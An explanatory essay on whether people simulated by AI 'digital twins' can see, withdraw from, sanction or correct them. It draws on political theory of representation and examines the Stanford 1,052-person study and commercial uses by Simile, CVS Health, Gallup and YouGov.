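# Representation without consent: what people simulated by AI can see, refuse and correct

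## Simulation, representation and accountability: the basic ideas

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the manner of a particular person or a typical member of a group. Researchers, companies and some public institutions use this ability to fill in surveys, try out policies, stage debates and draft statements, tasks for which they would once have had to ask people. A system's represented persons are the people whose views it purports to reproduce or on whose behalf it acts. Some sat for an interview and signed a form. Others have never heard of the system, and are represented because they posted on social media years ago or belong to a group that interests a client.

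Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, object that simulated people have no way to "see, sanction, or correct" systems that may materially affect their lives. They say developers turn to these people ad hoc to construct training data and are not accountable to them afterwards. They make this objection in two sentences of their review of earlier work and do not test it. They also had a reason to make it, because they were introducing Habermolt, a platform where AI agents deliberate for users who can inspect and edit what the agents submit. The objection may well be true of some simulations and false of others. It also groups together powers that people can hold separately. For example, a person may be able to read what a model produces in their name but have no means of changing it.

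The objection rests on a difference in how long data collection and simulation last. Collection ends when the interviewer files the volunteer's transcript, but a model that draws on the transcript can produce answers for years, to questions nobody had thought of at the time of the interview and for clients who did not yet exist. Accountability to the volunteer would have to last as long as that use does.

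### How a model comes to imitate someone

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in the text it receives. Changing the text changes the likely continuation, and much of the simulation of people relies on this alone. An operator (the person or firm that runs the simulation) writes a short profile into the prompt, such as "a 52-year-old nurse in rural Ohio who votes Republican", adds a survey question and collects the answer. The result is a synthetic respondent, a simulated survey-taker that doesn't correspond to any single real person. By running many profiles in the same proportions as a census, the operator obtains something that looks like a poll. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reviews, among other studies, one that used demographic prompts to investigate how closely a model's answers follow the distribution of answers in real subpopulations.

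To imitate one real person, the operator replaces the profile with material from that person, such as an interview transcript, earlier survey answers, emails or posts. A model set up with this material to answer or act as the person would is called a digital twin, though Low and colleagues also apply the term to models of whole populations. A Stanford-led team has simulated 1,052 volunteers from interviews.

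Fine-tuning costs more than prompting. The developer continues training the model on examples of what the person or group wrote or chose, which changes the model's numerical weights rather than its prompt. The choice of method matters to anyone who later wants to leave, because an operator can delete a transcript from a prompt in seconds, but removing one person's contribution from the weights is much harder. The surest way is to train the model again without it.

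With either method, the model adds much that the person did not provide. An interview about work and family may contain no opinion on a proposed bus lane. If asked about it, the twin will still produce an opinion, based on a few clues in the transcript and on patterns in the writing of a vast number of other people.

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani think the word "twin" hides how loosely the simulation resembles the person (*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, 2026). In engineering, a digital twin needs a continuous stream of data to keep it in step with a physical object. A car's dashboard qualifies, but a static three-dimensional model does not, however exact. A twin built from one interview is closer to the static model, since the volunteer may change her mind the following week. Annoni and colleagues consider three things the metaphor could mean for a person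 and argue that current systems satisfy none. The least demanding reading requires only outputs that the person, or someone well informed about them, would recognise. Ideally the person reads the outputs and judges that they could have said this and would endorse it. Nobody can run that test without showing the person the output, so an operator who keeps a twin secret also gives up one of the better checks on its accuracy.

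### When a prediction becomes someone's voice

Suppose a town is deciding on that bus lane, and Maria lives on the route. A planner might use a twin to predict that she would oppose it. The planner might also enter an objection into the record as hers, or the twin might cast her vote in an online ballot. In the first case the planner is predicting Maria's view, in the second the planner is speaking for her, and in the third the twin is acting for her, but the model's output could be the same sentence each time.

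The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a related distinction, drawn by the political theorist Thomas Fossen, between portraying something as something, as a picture does, and acting for someone, as an elected member does for voters. A bad portrait may offend the sitter without committing her to anything, while a bad agent can make binding decisions for her, such as signing away her house.

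*Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024), a philosophical study of unelected spokespeople, argues that the audience turns the portrait into an agent. Suppose a neighbour goes to a council meeting meaning to speak only for herself. If the councillors treat her complaints as the neighbourhood's, they make her its representative, whether or not she or the neighbourhood wanted that. Audiences do this when they ascribe a speaker's statements to the group, treat the speaker as a credible source on what the group wants, rely on the speaker's word to work out its preferences, or invite the speaker to stand in for it.

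The same reasoning applies to the town. If the planner uses simulated residents to find confusing questions in a draft questionnaire before sending it to real residents, the simulation remains a prediction. If the planning committee reads the simulated answers under the heading "residents' views" and cancels the public meeting, it has treated those answers as the residents' input, and the simulation has become the residents' representative. Neither the developer's intentions nor a disclaimer on the developer's website determines whether the simulation represents the residents. Townsend and Lupin describe human cases in which an audience keeps treating someone as a group's spokesperson even though both the group and that person object.

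The analogy is limited because Salkin's representatives are people, alone or in groups. They can owe duties to those they represent even when an audience forces the role on them, and refusing the role does not always free them of it. Nobody can hold a language model to such duties, so they have to fall on those who build it, run it or rely on it. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish between systems that substitute for someone who wants to delegate a task and systems that displace someone to that person's detriment. An AI representative, meaning an agent that takes part in a decision on behalf of a particular person, is a substitute if that person sent it. Simulated residents who replace a public meeting displace the real residents. Olteanu and colleagues also grade how much control a person has over a simulation, from none, through consultation at particular moments, to full ownership from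 development onwards.

### Permission beforehand and answerability afterwards

Most discussions of representation still start with Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin examined several senses of the word, one of which concerns formal arrangements and has two parts, authorization and accountability. Authorization is how a representative obtains standing, for instance by winning an election. Accountability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is either the ability of constituents to punish a representative who fails to act on their wishes, for instance by voting them out, or the representative's responsiveness to them. Elections can provide both authorization and accountability, but one can exist without the other. A volunteer who signs a consent form for a digital twin has authorized it but may have no way to punish anyone for what it produces.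 Someone whose posts a researcher copied may be able to sue despite having authorized nothing.

Pitkin gave accountability little weight, calling it "not an important strand" in the literature, but one of her remarks about it applies closely to simulation. In descriptive representation, a representative is good to the extent that they resemble the people they represent. Developers apply the same standard when they report how closely a twin's answers match those of the real person. Pitkin objected that this view left "no room for representation as accountability". A twin can match a person's answers very well without being accountable to anyone.

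The political theorist Jane Mansbridge has argued that when voters can pick a politician who already wants what they want, they do better to put their effort into choosing well than into monitoring and punishment. A defender of simulation could similarly argue that a twin that closely matches its original has less need of a complaints procedure. But Mansbridge assumes that the represented choose their representative. Her model also keeps sanctions in reserve and obliges representatives to explain the reasons for what they did. A person whose twin a company assembled from old posts did not choose it and may never hear the reasons for what it did.

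Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, examine bodies such as the World Bank, which have power over people who never voted for them. Accountability, they write, means that some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether the others have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. This requires information and sanctions, but the parties must also recognise which standards apply and who is entitled to hold the powerful to account.

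For a digital twin, accountability means that the volunteer has to know what the twin has produced. She needs a sanction she can impose, such as dismissal, withdrawal, a complaint or a lawsuit. She also needs a rule, accepted by the operator, about what counts as misrepresenting her. The rule may be the hardest part to supply. It would have to settle, for example, whether the twin is wrong if it gives the answer she would have given last year, or if it states her real opinion more bluntly than she would in public.

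Grant and Keohane also explain how an organisation can be closely supervised and still look unaccountable. In their delegation model, the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power, while in their participation model they answer to those whom their actions affect. World Bank officials say they answer to their supervisors and the member states, but campaigners object that the poor people affected by the Bank's policies have no say in them. A firm that sells simulated opinion research is in much the same position. Its clients can question its accuracy and take their business elsewhere, but the people it simulates are not its clients.

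People who are represented are sometimes too weak to sanction those with more power. In *Accountability in an unequal world*, Rubenstein (2007) considers this inequality unlikely to disappear soon and proposes surrogate accountability as a second-best. For simulated people, the surrogate would be a third party, such as a regulator or an ethics board, that oversees the system because they cannot. Rubenstein grants that surrogate accountability has some benefits but considers it usually inferior to the standard kind. One foreseeable weakness with simulation is that an ethics board that approves a study before it begins oversees the collection of data but may never look at the outputs.

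### Representatives whom nobody chose

None of this shows that speaking for people without their permission is always wrong. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether the practice is ever valid, especially when the speaker is unlike those people or more privileged. According to the encyclopedia article *Linda Martín Alcoff*, the essay's advice to would-be speakers includes asking whether a desire to dominate motivates them, noticing how words change meaning in a different social setting, and taking accountability seriously.

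In *The Representative Claim*, Saward treats representation as a claim to stand for others, which is always open to challenge and for which elections are only one setting. Saward later proposed a test of democratic legitimacy that requires evidence that the appropriate constituency accepts the claim under reasonable conditions of judgment. A secret simulation fails this test because the people it simulates do not know it exists and so can neither accept nor reject the claim.

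Salkin defends unelected representatives chiefly because some groups would otherwise have nobody to speak for them. In the United States, residency restrictions can leave registered sex offenders with almost nowhere to live, and few legislators will take up the matter because they fear their own voters. Advocacy groups and documentary makers can take it up without risking an elected office. Undocumented and disenfranchised people depend on similar help. Salkin even allows outsiders to speak for a group in certain conditions, for example when its members cannot be present, when an audience would not believe them, or when coming forward would expose them to serious harm. One could argue on the same grounds for simulating people whom no survey reaches, and that argument is worth considering.

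The dangers carry over too. An unelected representative may misstate what the group wants, or draw attention to some members at the expense of others. They may also fill a place that a member could have taken. The journalist George Monbiot made this last charge against the singer Bono, arguing that world leaders saw him as the representative of the poor and so did not invite the poor to speak. The represented have few remedies because, as Salkin writes, "One cannot, after all, impeach the unelected."

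Salkin responds by attaching duties to the practice, some of which fall on the audience. Before treating a party as speaking for a group, an audience should have concluded that the party plausibly knows enough, that it is willing, and that the group has authorized it or would do so. The audience should also have dealt with any standing presumption against the arrangement. Salkin concedes that these conditions are hard to meet. Representatives should consult the group, be open with it, welcome its criticism and tolerate its dissent. In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin (2021) groups such duties under "democracy within". A simulation cannot fulfill them unless somebody goes back to the people it simulates.

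### Consent to the data, to the twin and to its use

Consent is the safeguard researchers know best, but a single signature can cover very different things. A person may agree to answer questions, to have a model of her built from the answers, or to particular uses of that model by particular users. Agreeing to an interview does not imply agreeing to be modelled, and a volunteer who is happy for sociologists to question her model may object when an insurer does.

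Philosophers have proposed a principle for "digital duplicates", a broader term for partial and at least semi-autonomous digital copies of real people, that makes some of these distinctions explicit. Creating and using a duplicate is permissible, on this principle, if five things hold:

- The person has given informed consent both to its creation and to its ongoing use.
- It does at least some good.
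- Third parties know that they are dealing with a duplicate.
- Someone has taken appropriate steps to limit the harm.
- The occasion does not call for the real person's presence.

Under the consent condition, the person must know who is copying them and why. They should be able to try out the duplicate, and veto it, before it reaches anyone else. They may withdraw at any time, and they must consent again to any planned change in the duplicate's form or use.

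Under the principle, a use that meets all five conditions is permissible, and a use that doesn't meet them all may still be. Its proponents expect the condition about harm to be the hardest to satisfy, because digital files are easy to copy and whoever makes a duplicate may lose control of it. Copying also weakens the right to withdraw, since ending the use of one's twin achieves little once copies are in circulation.

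Even this strict form of consent, which lets a person opt in, preview her twin and withdraw, does not clearly entitle her to have a wrong answer corrected while the twin stays in use, or to hold anyone accountable for the mistake. One could read both rights into the duty to limit harm, but the principle does not state them. Without them, a person whose twin misrepresents her must either accept it or withdraw, and if she withdraws, the decision-maker may hear nothing from her.

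### The comparison with ordinary statistics

Statisticians have long modelled people without asking them. Pollsters survey a thousand voters to estimate the views of millions, demographers fill gaps in a census by inference, and insurers set a driver's premium using the records of similar drivers. Hardly anyone thinks that voters who weren't polled should be able to penalise the pollster. Why should a synthetic respondent be treated differently from a poll estimate just because it answers in sentences?

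This objection seems right for much simulation. If an analyst produces an aggregate forecast and reports its error honestly, and the reader treats it as a forecast, the analyst hasn't spoken for anyone. But a poll starts from people who heard the question and chose to answer it, and sampling theory gives an estimate of how far off the result may be. A synthetic respondent can answer a question that no member of the group has ever been asked, with no comparable way to calculate the error. The form of the output matters too. "Fifty-four per cent of nurses oppose the plan" is a statement about nurses, while "I oppose the plan because of what happened on my ward" adds a made-up reason and history. If the twin bears a real nurse's name, readers will attribute both to her.

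Some critics object to replacing people with a model at all, even an accurate one. Olteanu and colleagues report the argument that simulating research participants repeats the exclusion of minoritised groups from decisions, and abandons the sharing of power that inclusion was supposed to bring. A poll deserves the same criticism when officials misuse it as a reason not to meet anyone.

Ordinary statistics are sometimes subject to accountability too. When records and scores affect an identifiable person, people expect rights over them. American consumers, for example, can see their credit files and dispute errors. This precedent makes a strong case for individual rights over digital twins and AI representatives. The case is weaker for synthetic respondents, because no one person can say "that is not what I think" and a group or a surrogate would have to check the answers instead.

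### Questions to ask of a simulation

To judge whether a simulation is accountable to the people it represents, one can ask five questions about the powers they have. Each question needs its own answer because an operator who grants one power may withhold the others.

| Question | What a yes requires | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person see? | They know that the simulation exists, and can read what it produces in their name and find out who uses it | A general notice that data may serve research |
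| Can the person withdraw? | The operator stops using their data or twin after they change their mind | A right to leave the interview early |
| Can the person sanction? | They can impose a cost on someone responsible, through dismissal, withdrawal, a complaint or a lawsuit | A feedback form that nobody has to act on |
| Can the person correct? | The operator changes what the system produces and, where possible, what it has already produced | An edited profile, while the old answers stay in circulation |
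| Does anyone do so for them? | A regulator, ethics board or other surrogate inspects outputs and can intervene for as long as the system is in use | One approval before data collection starts |

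## The Stanford study of 1,052 people and the companies that followed

Volunteers who sit for an interview and sign a consent form can hold a simulation to account more easily than most simulated people, because they know it exists, they have agreed to it, and the researchers know how to reach them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans, built a digital twin of each and measured how often the twins gave the same answers as the people they were modeled on. The Stanford-led team published the paper in November 2024 and revised it in November 2026. Between those dates, three of the researchers founded Simile, which sells simulations of people to businesses, and the polling firms Gallup and YouGov also began working with twins.

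### From interview to twin

Bovitz, a recruitment firm, found participants who together resembled the US adult population in age, race, gender, region, education and politics. Each of them talked for two hours with an AI interviewer, which spoke its questions and transcribed the replies. The script came from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview people across the United States about their lives. It began with the participant's life story and later turned to subjects such as race and policing. On average, the interviewer added 82 follow-up questions and the participant spoke about 6,500 words. One published excerpt covers a childhood head injury, years of depression, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and a parent's cancer.

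After the interview, the participants filled in a personality questionnaire and the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five social-science experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could see how consistent people's own answers were.

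The basic twin required no training. In the 2024 version, a program puts the whole transcript and a question in the prompt of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and instructs it to predict the participant's answer. The program also adds stored notes to the prompt. To produce them, GPT-4o earlier read the transcript as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and wrote up to 20 observations in each role. The program selects the set that best suits each question. In one man's file, GPT-4o, as the psychologist, inferred a strong wish for independence, partly from his frustration with an overprotective mother.

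The researchers told the interviewer to change the subject if a participant explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons, but they told the twin to guess from the options presented. A participant could therefore withhold something in the interview, and her twin would still give an answer about it to anyone who asked.

### How often the twins were right

Park and colleagues built twins from five kinds of material. Some twins had only a few demographic facts, such as age, gender, race and political ideology. Others had the participant's interview, her survey answers, both of these, or a paragraph she had written about herself. When a twin had survey answers, the researchers withheld those closest to the question they were asking.

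The revised version gives these results for the General Social Survey, on which random guessing would match about 27% of answers:

| Who or what answers | Share of the participant's original answers matched |
|---|---|
| Twin built from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin built from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

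Demographic facts accounted for most of the twins' accuracy. The two-hour interview added nine percentage points, and survey answers added about three more. In the 2024 version, a test on 100 participants found that survey answers added nothing to the interview. If the newer result holds, a company that wants better twins has a reason to keep collecting data.

The best-known figure from the study, 85%, comes from the 2024 version. There the interview twins matched 68.85% of answers and the participants repeated 81.25% of theirs. The researchers divided one figure by the other:

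normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin predicts correctly ÷ share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

Dividing is reasonable, because nobody can expect a twin to predict an answer that the person herself would change, but it makes the result easy to misread. One of the hosts of Latent Space's *Simulation*, an August 2026 podcast interview with the study's lead author, Joon Sung Park, described the headline figure as "85 percent accuracy". A twin with that score still gets about three answers in ten wrong. The ratio also doesn't show which answers are wrong. They could be on questions where the person wavers anyway, or they could misstate her settled convictions, which she would presumably mind much more.

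The interview twins were less accurate in the economic games. In one game, participants decided how to split five dollars with a stranger, and in others they chose whether to trust someone or contribute to a common pot. The 2024 version reports a moderate correlation of 0.66 between the interview twins' choices and the real ones. But their average error was no smaller than that of twins given only demographic facts or a short self-description, so two hours of life history didn't measurably help the model predict what a person would do with money. This result matters to any firm that wants to know what customers will buy rather than what they say about themselves.

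The five experiments tested whether twins as a group would respond to a change in circumstances as people did. Four of the five effects appeared among the participants, and the same four appeared among the twins, but they were larger among the twins. In an experiment on power and trust, the effect had a standardised size of 0.33 among the participants and 2.97 among the interview twins, nine times as large. In two other experiments, the twins' effect was more than three times as large. The effects fell in nearly the same order of size in both groups, which explains the correlation of 0.98 that the paper reports, but the twins' results would have badly misled anyone who used them to estimate the size of an effect.

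### What the participants agreed to

The team spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with an institutional review board, the ethics committee that vets research on people at an American university. In the consent terms, the researchers told participants that they would use the data to develop AI models that "aim to simulate how [they] might behave", and that other researchers might gain access to the data and the agents, but only for academic purposes.

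Participants can withdraw consent at any time, even after finishing the study. The team has promised to honour removal requests for 25 years, to the best of its ability. The youngest participant was 18 and would be in her early forties when that promise expires.

The researchers also warned participants about privacy risks they couldn't prevent. A program had replaced names with pseudonyms, but a life story can still identify the person who told it, and the researchers acknowledge in the terms that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging." They also warn that future models may be able to infer more from the same material, so they promise to tell participants about significant changes in the models' capabilities that may affect their privacy.

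This last promise is a good one, because a twin can change while its transcript stays the same. With a stronger model, the same transcript may reveal things that the participant never mentioned and that the 2024 model could not have inferred. But the notice would cover only what a twin could do, not who had questioned it, what they had asked, or what it had answered.

In the revised version, Park and colleagues state that the data will not be used commercially, and they declare their interests in Simile. The terms go further than a general permission to use data for research, because they cover the making of the twin and limit its users to academics. But they do not let a participant try out her twin and veto it before anyone else uses it, which the principle for digital duplicates would require.

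### Who can read the audit log

*AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article about the study published in January 2025 by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), said that the team had set up an audit log for every agent, which let participants see what their agents were doing and have "complete control over them". Park compared an agent to genomic data and said that it should belong to the person it portrays.

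If participants had this, they would have the first of the powers that accountability needs, but the 2024 version of the paper does not show that they do. In it, Park and colleagues write that they "will maintain an audit log" of how researchers use the system, and that monitoring may lead them to widen or restrict access. Stanford would use such a log to supervise researchers. Park and colleagues mention no way for participants to read it, and they describe it as a plan, whereas HAI's article describes it as already in place. The plan was in a section on research access in the paper's supplement, and the revised supplement's contents list no longer includes that section.

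The most likely explanation is that the team intended participants to have this access and the article reported the intention as fact. Park said in the article that a person who no longer wants to take part "should be able to remove your agent from all contexts where it is functioning", which supports that reading.

Under the access plan in the 2024 version, any academic who signed an agreement could get totals for groups of twins on fixed questionnaires. A researcher whose project passed a review could also ask individual twins new questions and read each reply. The plan does not list participants among the people who would receive these replies, so participants could not read their own twins' answers about abortion or the police, even though a stranger at another university could.

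The worst case Park and colleagues describe is that someone manipulates a twin into producing harmful or defamatory statements and attributes them to the real participant. They address this risk by controlling access to the twins. Once such a statement has appeared, the only option they describe for the participant is to withdraw.

### Wrong answers that nobody could correct

Participants could not correct their twins, although few projects could have made it so easy. The researchers had both the twin's answer and the real one for every survey question, so they knew of tens of thousands of cases in which a twin had misstated a person's view. Participants had accounts on the study's website and returned there after two weeks to repeat the survey, but the procedure has no step that shows them their twins' answers.

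There was a sound reason not to let participants edit the twins' answers during the test, since the accuracy figures would then have measured the editing. That reason no longer applied once the test ended. Stanford planned to keep the twins available for new questions from other researchers, and participants' corrections at that stage would have improved the collection.

Participants need to be able to correct the stored notes as much as the answers. A participant might accept everything in her transcript and still disagree with what GPT-4o, in the role of a psychologist, concluded from it. Those conclusions go into the prompt with the transcript and influence later answers, but she can't inspect or dispute them as she could the entries in her credit file.

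In the retest, participants changed their answers to about one question in five. The researchers used this to measure inconsistency and scored the twins against the first set of answers. But a new answer may reflect a change of mind. A right to correct a twin would have to let a participant replace her old view with her current one, even if the twin accurately reflected what she said two weeks before.

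### What deletion removes

Withdrawal works well when a twin is just a prompt. Once the team deletes the transcript and notes, the program has nothing to send the model with the next question, so the twin stops working.

For a deletion to be complete, the team has to find everything, including copies and summaries. In one exploratory test, the researchers condensed interviews into bullet points and discarded the original wording. Twins built from the bullet points reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.85 for twins built from the full transcripts. If the team missed a file of that kind, it could still be used to build a twin almost as accurate as the original. The team also can't delete answers that other researchers have already downloaded or published.

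Deleting part of an interview has little effect on the twin's accuracy. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of the interview at random, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above the 60.4% achieved with demographic facts alone. A few passages evidently suffice for most of what the model can infer. A participant who regretted part of what she had said and had it deleted could hardly count on the twin becoming much vaguer about her. She might do somewhat better than the random test suggests by choosing the most revealing passages, but she would have to guess which ones the model drew on most.

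Fine-tuning is harder to undo, because each step of training builds on the one before. The developer shows the model one example, or a small batch, at a time and adjusts the weights slightly after each. If w is the full set of weights, the adjustment at step t is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(x(t), w(t))

Here x(t) is the example, g is the direction of weight change that would most increase the model's error on that example, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a participant's answers are example 500. The adjustment for example 501, and every adjustment after it, then depends on weights that her answers have already changed. Her contribution has no separate location in the finished model. Even if the developer had recorded the exact adjustment at step 500 and subtracted it, the later adjustments would still reflect her answers. Deleting her file from the developer's disk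 prevents further training on it but does not change the trained weights.

Developers can avoid some of this by keeping what they learn from each person in a separate adapter from the start, and deleting it when the person leaves. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged model. In the revised Stanford study, Park and colleagues instead trained adapters that learn from other participants' answers how to predict a given person's. They used Qwen, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Because each participant's answers help to simulate other people, the team can delete a participant's twin at once if she withdraws, but it would have to retrain the adapters trained on her answers to remove her influence from the other twins.

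How much this matters depends on what she objects to. If she doesn't want anyone to question a twin of her, deleting the transcript and notes gives her nearly all she wants, because one person's answers among a thousand don't represent her as an individual. Deletion is not enough if she objects to contributing to the system at all.

### Simile and the question of whose data it uses

Park launched Simile in 2025 with Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, Stanford professors who co-wrote the study, and Lainie Yallen, who came from other AI start-ups. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins*, first published in The New York Times, reports that Simile was valued at $2 billion in July 2026. Its clients include the pharmacy and health company CVS Health, the consulting group Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront. A client chooses a population on Simile's website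 and tests a product or message on it. The price depends partly on the number of agents. Simile puts its accuracy at 85% to 99%, but The Next Web's *To find out what customers think* (2026) notes that these are the company's own figures.

Published accounts do not clearly separate Simile from the Stanford study. The Times reports that Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people. *The Flight Simulator for Management*, CVS Health's white paper on its use of twins, credits Simile with recruiting more than 1,000 adults in 2024, then describes the Stanford study in detail. Simile did not exist in 2024. The Stanford team recruited those people, promised them academic use only, and now rules out commercial use of their data. The newspaper and CVS have most probably confused Simile with the Stanford team, although Simile may also have conducted similar interviews of its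 own. A Stanford participant who read either account could reasonably wonder whether her twin was testing advertisements for a pharmacy, a question that access to an audit log would settle.

Simile certainly took the study's method and reputation. CVS cites the 85% result as scientific support for its own programme. Researchers often build companies on their findings, and doing so breaks no promises to the participants. But the evidence for commercial twins comes from people who gave two-hour interviews, while the commercial twins themselves may be built from much less information.

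According to CVS Health (2026), its twins draw on 2.9 million "consented responses" from more than 400,000 participants in over 200 scenarios, an average of about seven responses a person. The Times report gives the number of twins as 400,000, but IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026) puts the number in use at over 100,000 and gives 400,000 as the number of people whose responses went into them. Whichever is right, seven responses are little basis for calling something a twin of a particular individual, though CVS also uses other material, including interviews and past choices.

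It isn't clear where the responses came from, either. Sri Narasimhan, the CVS vice-president in charge, told IT Brew that they came from AI-moderated interviews, such as ones that asked people who fill prescriptions about their experiences. But CVS's figures match those of a research dataset called SocSci210, which, according to Turing Post, holds 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social-science experiments. The match could be a coincidence. Park also told Latent Space about a model trained on experiments from an open-science platform, apparently the same line of work, and said that Simile doesn't sell it. If CVS was counting SocSci210, though, "consented" would mean that people had agreed to take part in an academic experiment, not to stand in for a pharmacy's customers.

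Park's account of the people Simile recruits itself is more reassuring. The company finds them "with consent, and with incentives", and they know they are joining a community to share data and "have themselves represented in different forms". By that account, they consent to having a twin as well as to being interviewed. But Simile also receives data from its clients about how their users behave, and those users didn't join Simile's community. CVS calibrates its twins with customer records, calls to customer support and the results of tests on its website or messages. Its white paper describes this as "subject to consent and governance" but doesn't specify what customers have consented to.

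Simile also alters its models' weights by training them on behavioural data, some of it from experiments with real stakes, such as an online shop that delivers whatever the participant buys. Park argues that prompting alone cannot teach a model how people behave, since text from the web mostly records what people say about themselves. Training may be the right response to the twins' poor results in the economic games, but it also makes deletion harder. When someone leaves Simile's community, her influence on the model remains even if the company deletes her file.

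### Questions too sensitive to ask

CVS values the twins partly because it can ask them questions it would hesitate to ask patients. The white paper gives the example of people who don't take their medicine out of shame or fear. Interviewing them about it can be distressing, as can asking patients to relive bad experiences with their health. CVS researchers asked follow-up questions of the twins of patients who weren't taking their medication, and the answers pointed to confusion over instructions, anxiety about refill timing, and past frustrations with service.

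This approach has some merit. The company spares patients a painful conversation, and they benefit if it then writes clearer instructions. The findings concern groups, and nobody at CVS needs to know which patient a twin imitates. Narasimhan and the white paper both present simulation as a way to decide what to test on real people, and CVS reserves live studies for high-stakes choices.

Yet a patient is entitled to keep quiet about her shame, and the twin lets others learn about it anyway. In an interview with IT Brew, Ricardo Mayerhofer, an engineer at the digital-twin company Hopara, asks what a company can infer about real people from their twins, including their plans and weaknesses. In the medication case, the twin is used to make that kind of inference.

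The white paper also calls the twins an "amplification of customer voice" and a way to consult customers who can't be reached directly. By Salkin's reasoning about audiences, a company that listens to twins this way has made them the customers' representatives, and the customers should have some way to object to what the twins say. CVS's many checks serve its own managers. Experts review the results, a score shows how confident a manager can be in each one, and Narasimhan's team controls who may question the twins, because someone inexperienced "could make it say something". The white paper stresses that CVS can trace what drives a result, since each agent has a documented history of the data behind it, so the records a participant would need to see how CVS represents her may already exist. The white paper acknowledges that panel members need new norms and clear governance but proposes nothing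 specific for them.

CVS is also an investor in its supplier, Simile, through its venture-capital arm. The investment gives CVS a reason to want accurate twins and a reason to speak well of them.

### Gallup, YouGov and their panels

Polling firms have a longer relationship with the people they simulate, because panel members agree to answer surveys repeatedly. In autumn 2025 Gallup began in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its US panel, and it has used Simile's technology to build agents from the interviews. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe the work as an independent test of Simile's method. For questions close to the interview topics, the spread of simulated answers was similar enough to that of real answers for Gallup to continue, and it is now working with Simile to develop more collections of agents on other subjects.

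Gallup has set itself stricter public limits than CVS has. It will not use simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion, substitute them for real respondents in its tracking research, or present them as human responses. These commitments protect clients and readers from mistaking a simulation for a poll. They also give panel members some protection against having a twin's answers published as their own. But Marlar and Ritter do not explain what the members learned about the twins before their interviews, what Gallup paid them, or whether they can have a twin removed. Simile advertises a simulation platform based on Gallup's panel, so the members have good reason to want to know how widely their twins may be used.

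YouGov (2026) sells Parallax, a product in which AI twins answer a client's questions instantly and live panel members validate the answers within 30 minutes. YouGov separately invites its members to AI interviews, under rules set out in its *AI-powered interviews · FAQs*. Members see a privacy notice before each interview and can skip it without any effect on their account. They can't opt in or out permanently, because YouGov prefers to ask every time. Asking every time is good practice for collecting data, but it doesn't settle what happens to a twin between interviews.

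| Programme | What people learn beforehand | What they receive | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford study | That researchers will build models to simulate them, for academic use | $60 for the interview and first tests, $30 for the retest, and up to $10 from the games | Use of their data, on request, for 25 years |
| Simile's own recruits | That they will share data and be "represented in different forms", according to Park | "Incentives" | Park describes consent on joining; CVS's white paper gives no procedure for leaving |
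| Gallup's interviewed members | Gallup's announcement does not specify | Gallup's announcement does not specify | Gallup's announcement does not specify |
| YouGov's AI interviews | A privacy notice before each interview | Points for taking surveys | Each interview, one at a time |

Stanford's terms, from a university project with an ethics board, are the most explicit of the four. The researchers seem to regard such protection as necessary in general. Their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), urges policymakers and researchers to make sure that people who build similar agents use appropriate monitoring and consent mechanisms, because the agents hold sensitive data and can mimic individuals. Legal rights of access and erasure may also help members of commercial panels, whatever the companies' own terms provide.

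### Whether fresh data gives people control

Companies recognize that commercial twins go out of date. Gallup plans to measure how quickly its agents' predictions deteriorate once it stops updating them. YouGov promotes a "continuously updated" understanding of real people. Regular updating partly answers the objection by Annoni and colleagues that a twin without a steady stream of data is not a twin. It also brings the company back to the person at intervals, which seems to give her a chance to correct mistakes.

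If she has changed her mind about a new tax and Gallup asks her about taxes again, her twin can be updated to reflect her new view. But the company chooses the questions to improve its predictions. She doesn't see her twin's answers, so she can't tell which ones need correcting. If the twin has been misstating her view on immigration and nobody asks her about immigration, updates won't fix the error. Updates also don't change the answers the twin has already given to clients.

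YouGov's live validation comes closer to correction, because real people answer the same question as the twins. But the client sees the comparison, rather than the members. It can show that the twins as a group were wrong about a new snack or slogan without correcting any individual member's twin. For it to be full correction, YouGov would have to ask the members whose twins had answered, show them the twins' answers and let the members' own answers override them.

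Companies that need fresh data also depend on panel members' continued cooperation, which could give the members some power. If thousands of them refused further interviews until they could inspect their twins, the product would deteriorate and clients would notice. A single member has no such leverage. If she stops answering, her twin may go on producing answers from what she said last year, and become less like her the longer she stays away. She has no chance to refuse some updates, because a company like CVS can recalibrate a twin from support calls and customer records without asking the person it represents anything.

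A firm could fix this by retiring the twin of anyone who has stopped taking part. It could use Gallup's measurements of how quickly predictions become less accurate to decide how long to wait.

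## A public dataset and copied social media accounts

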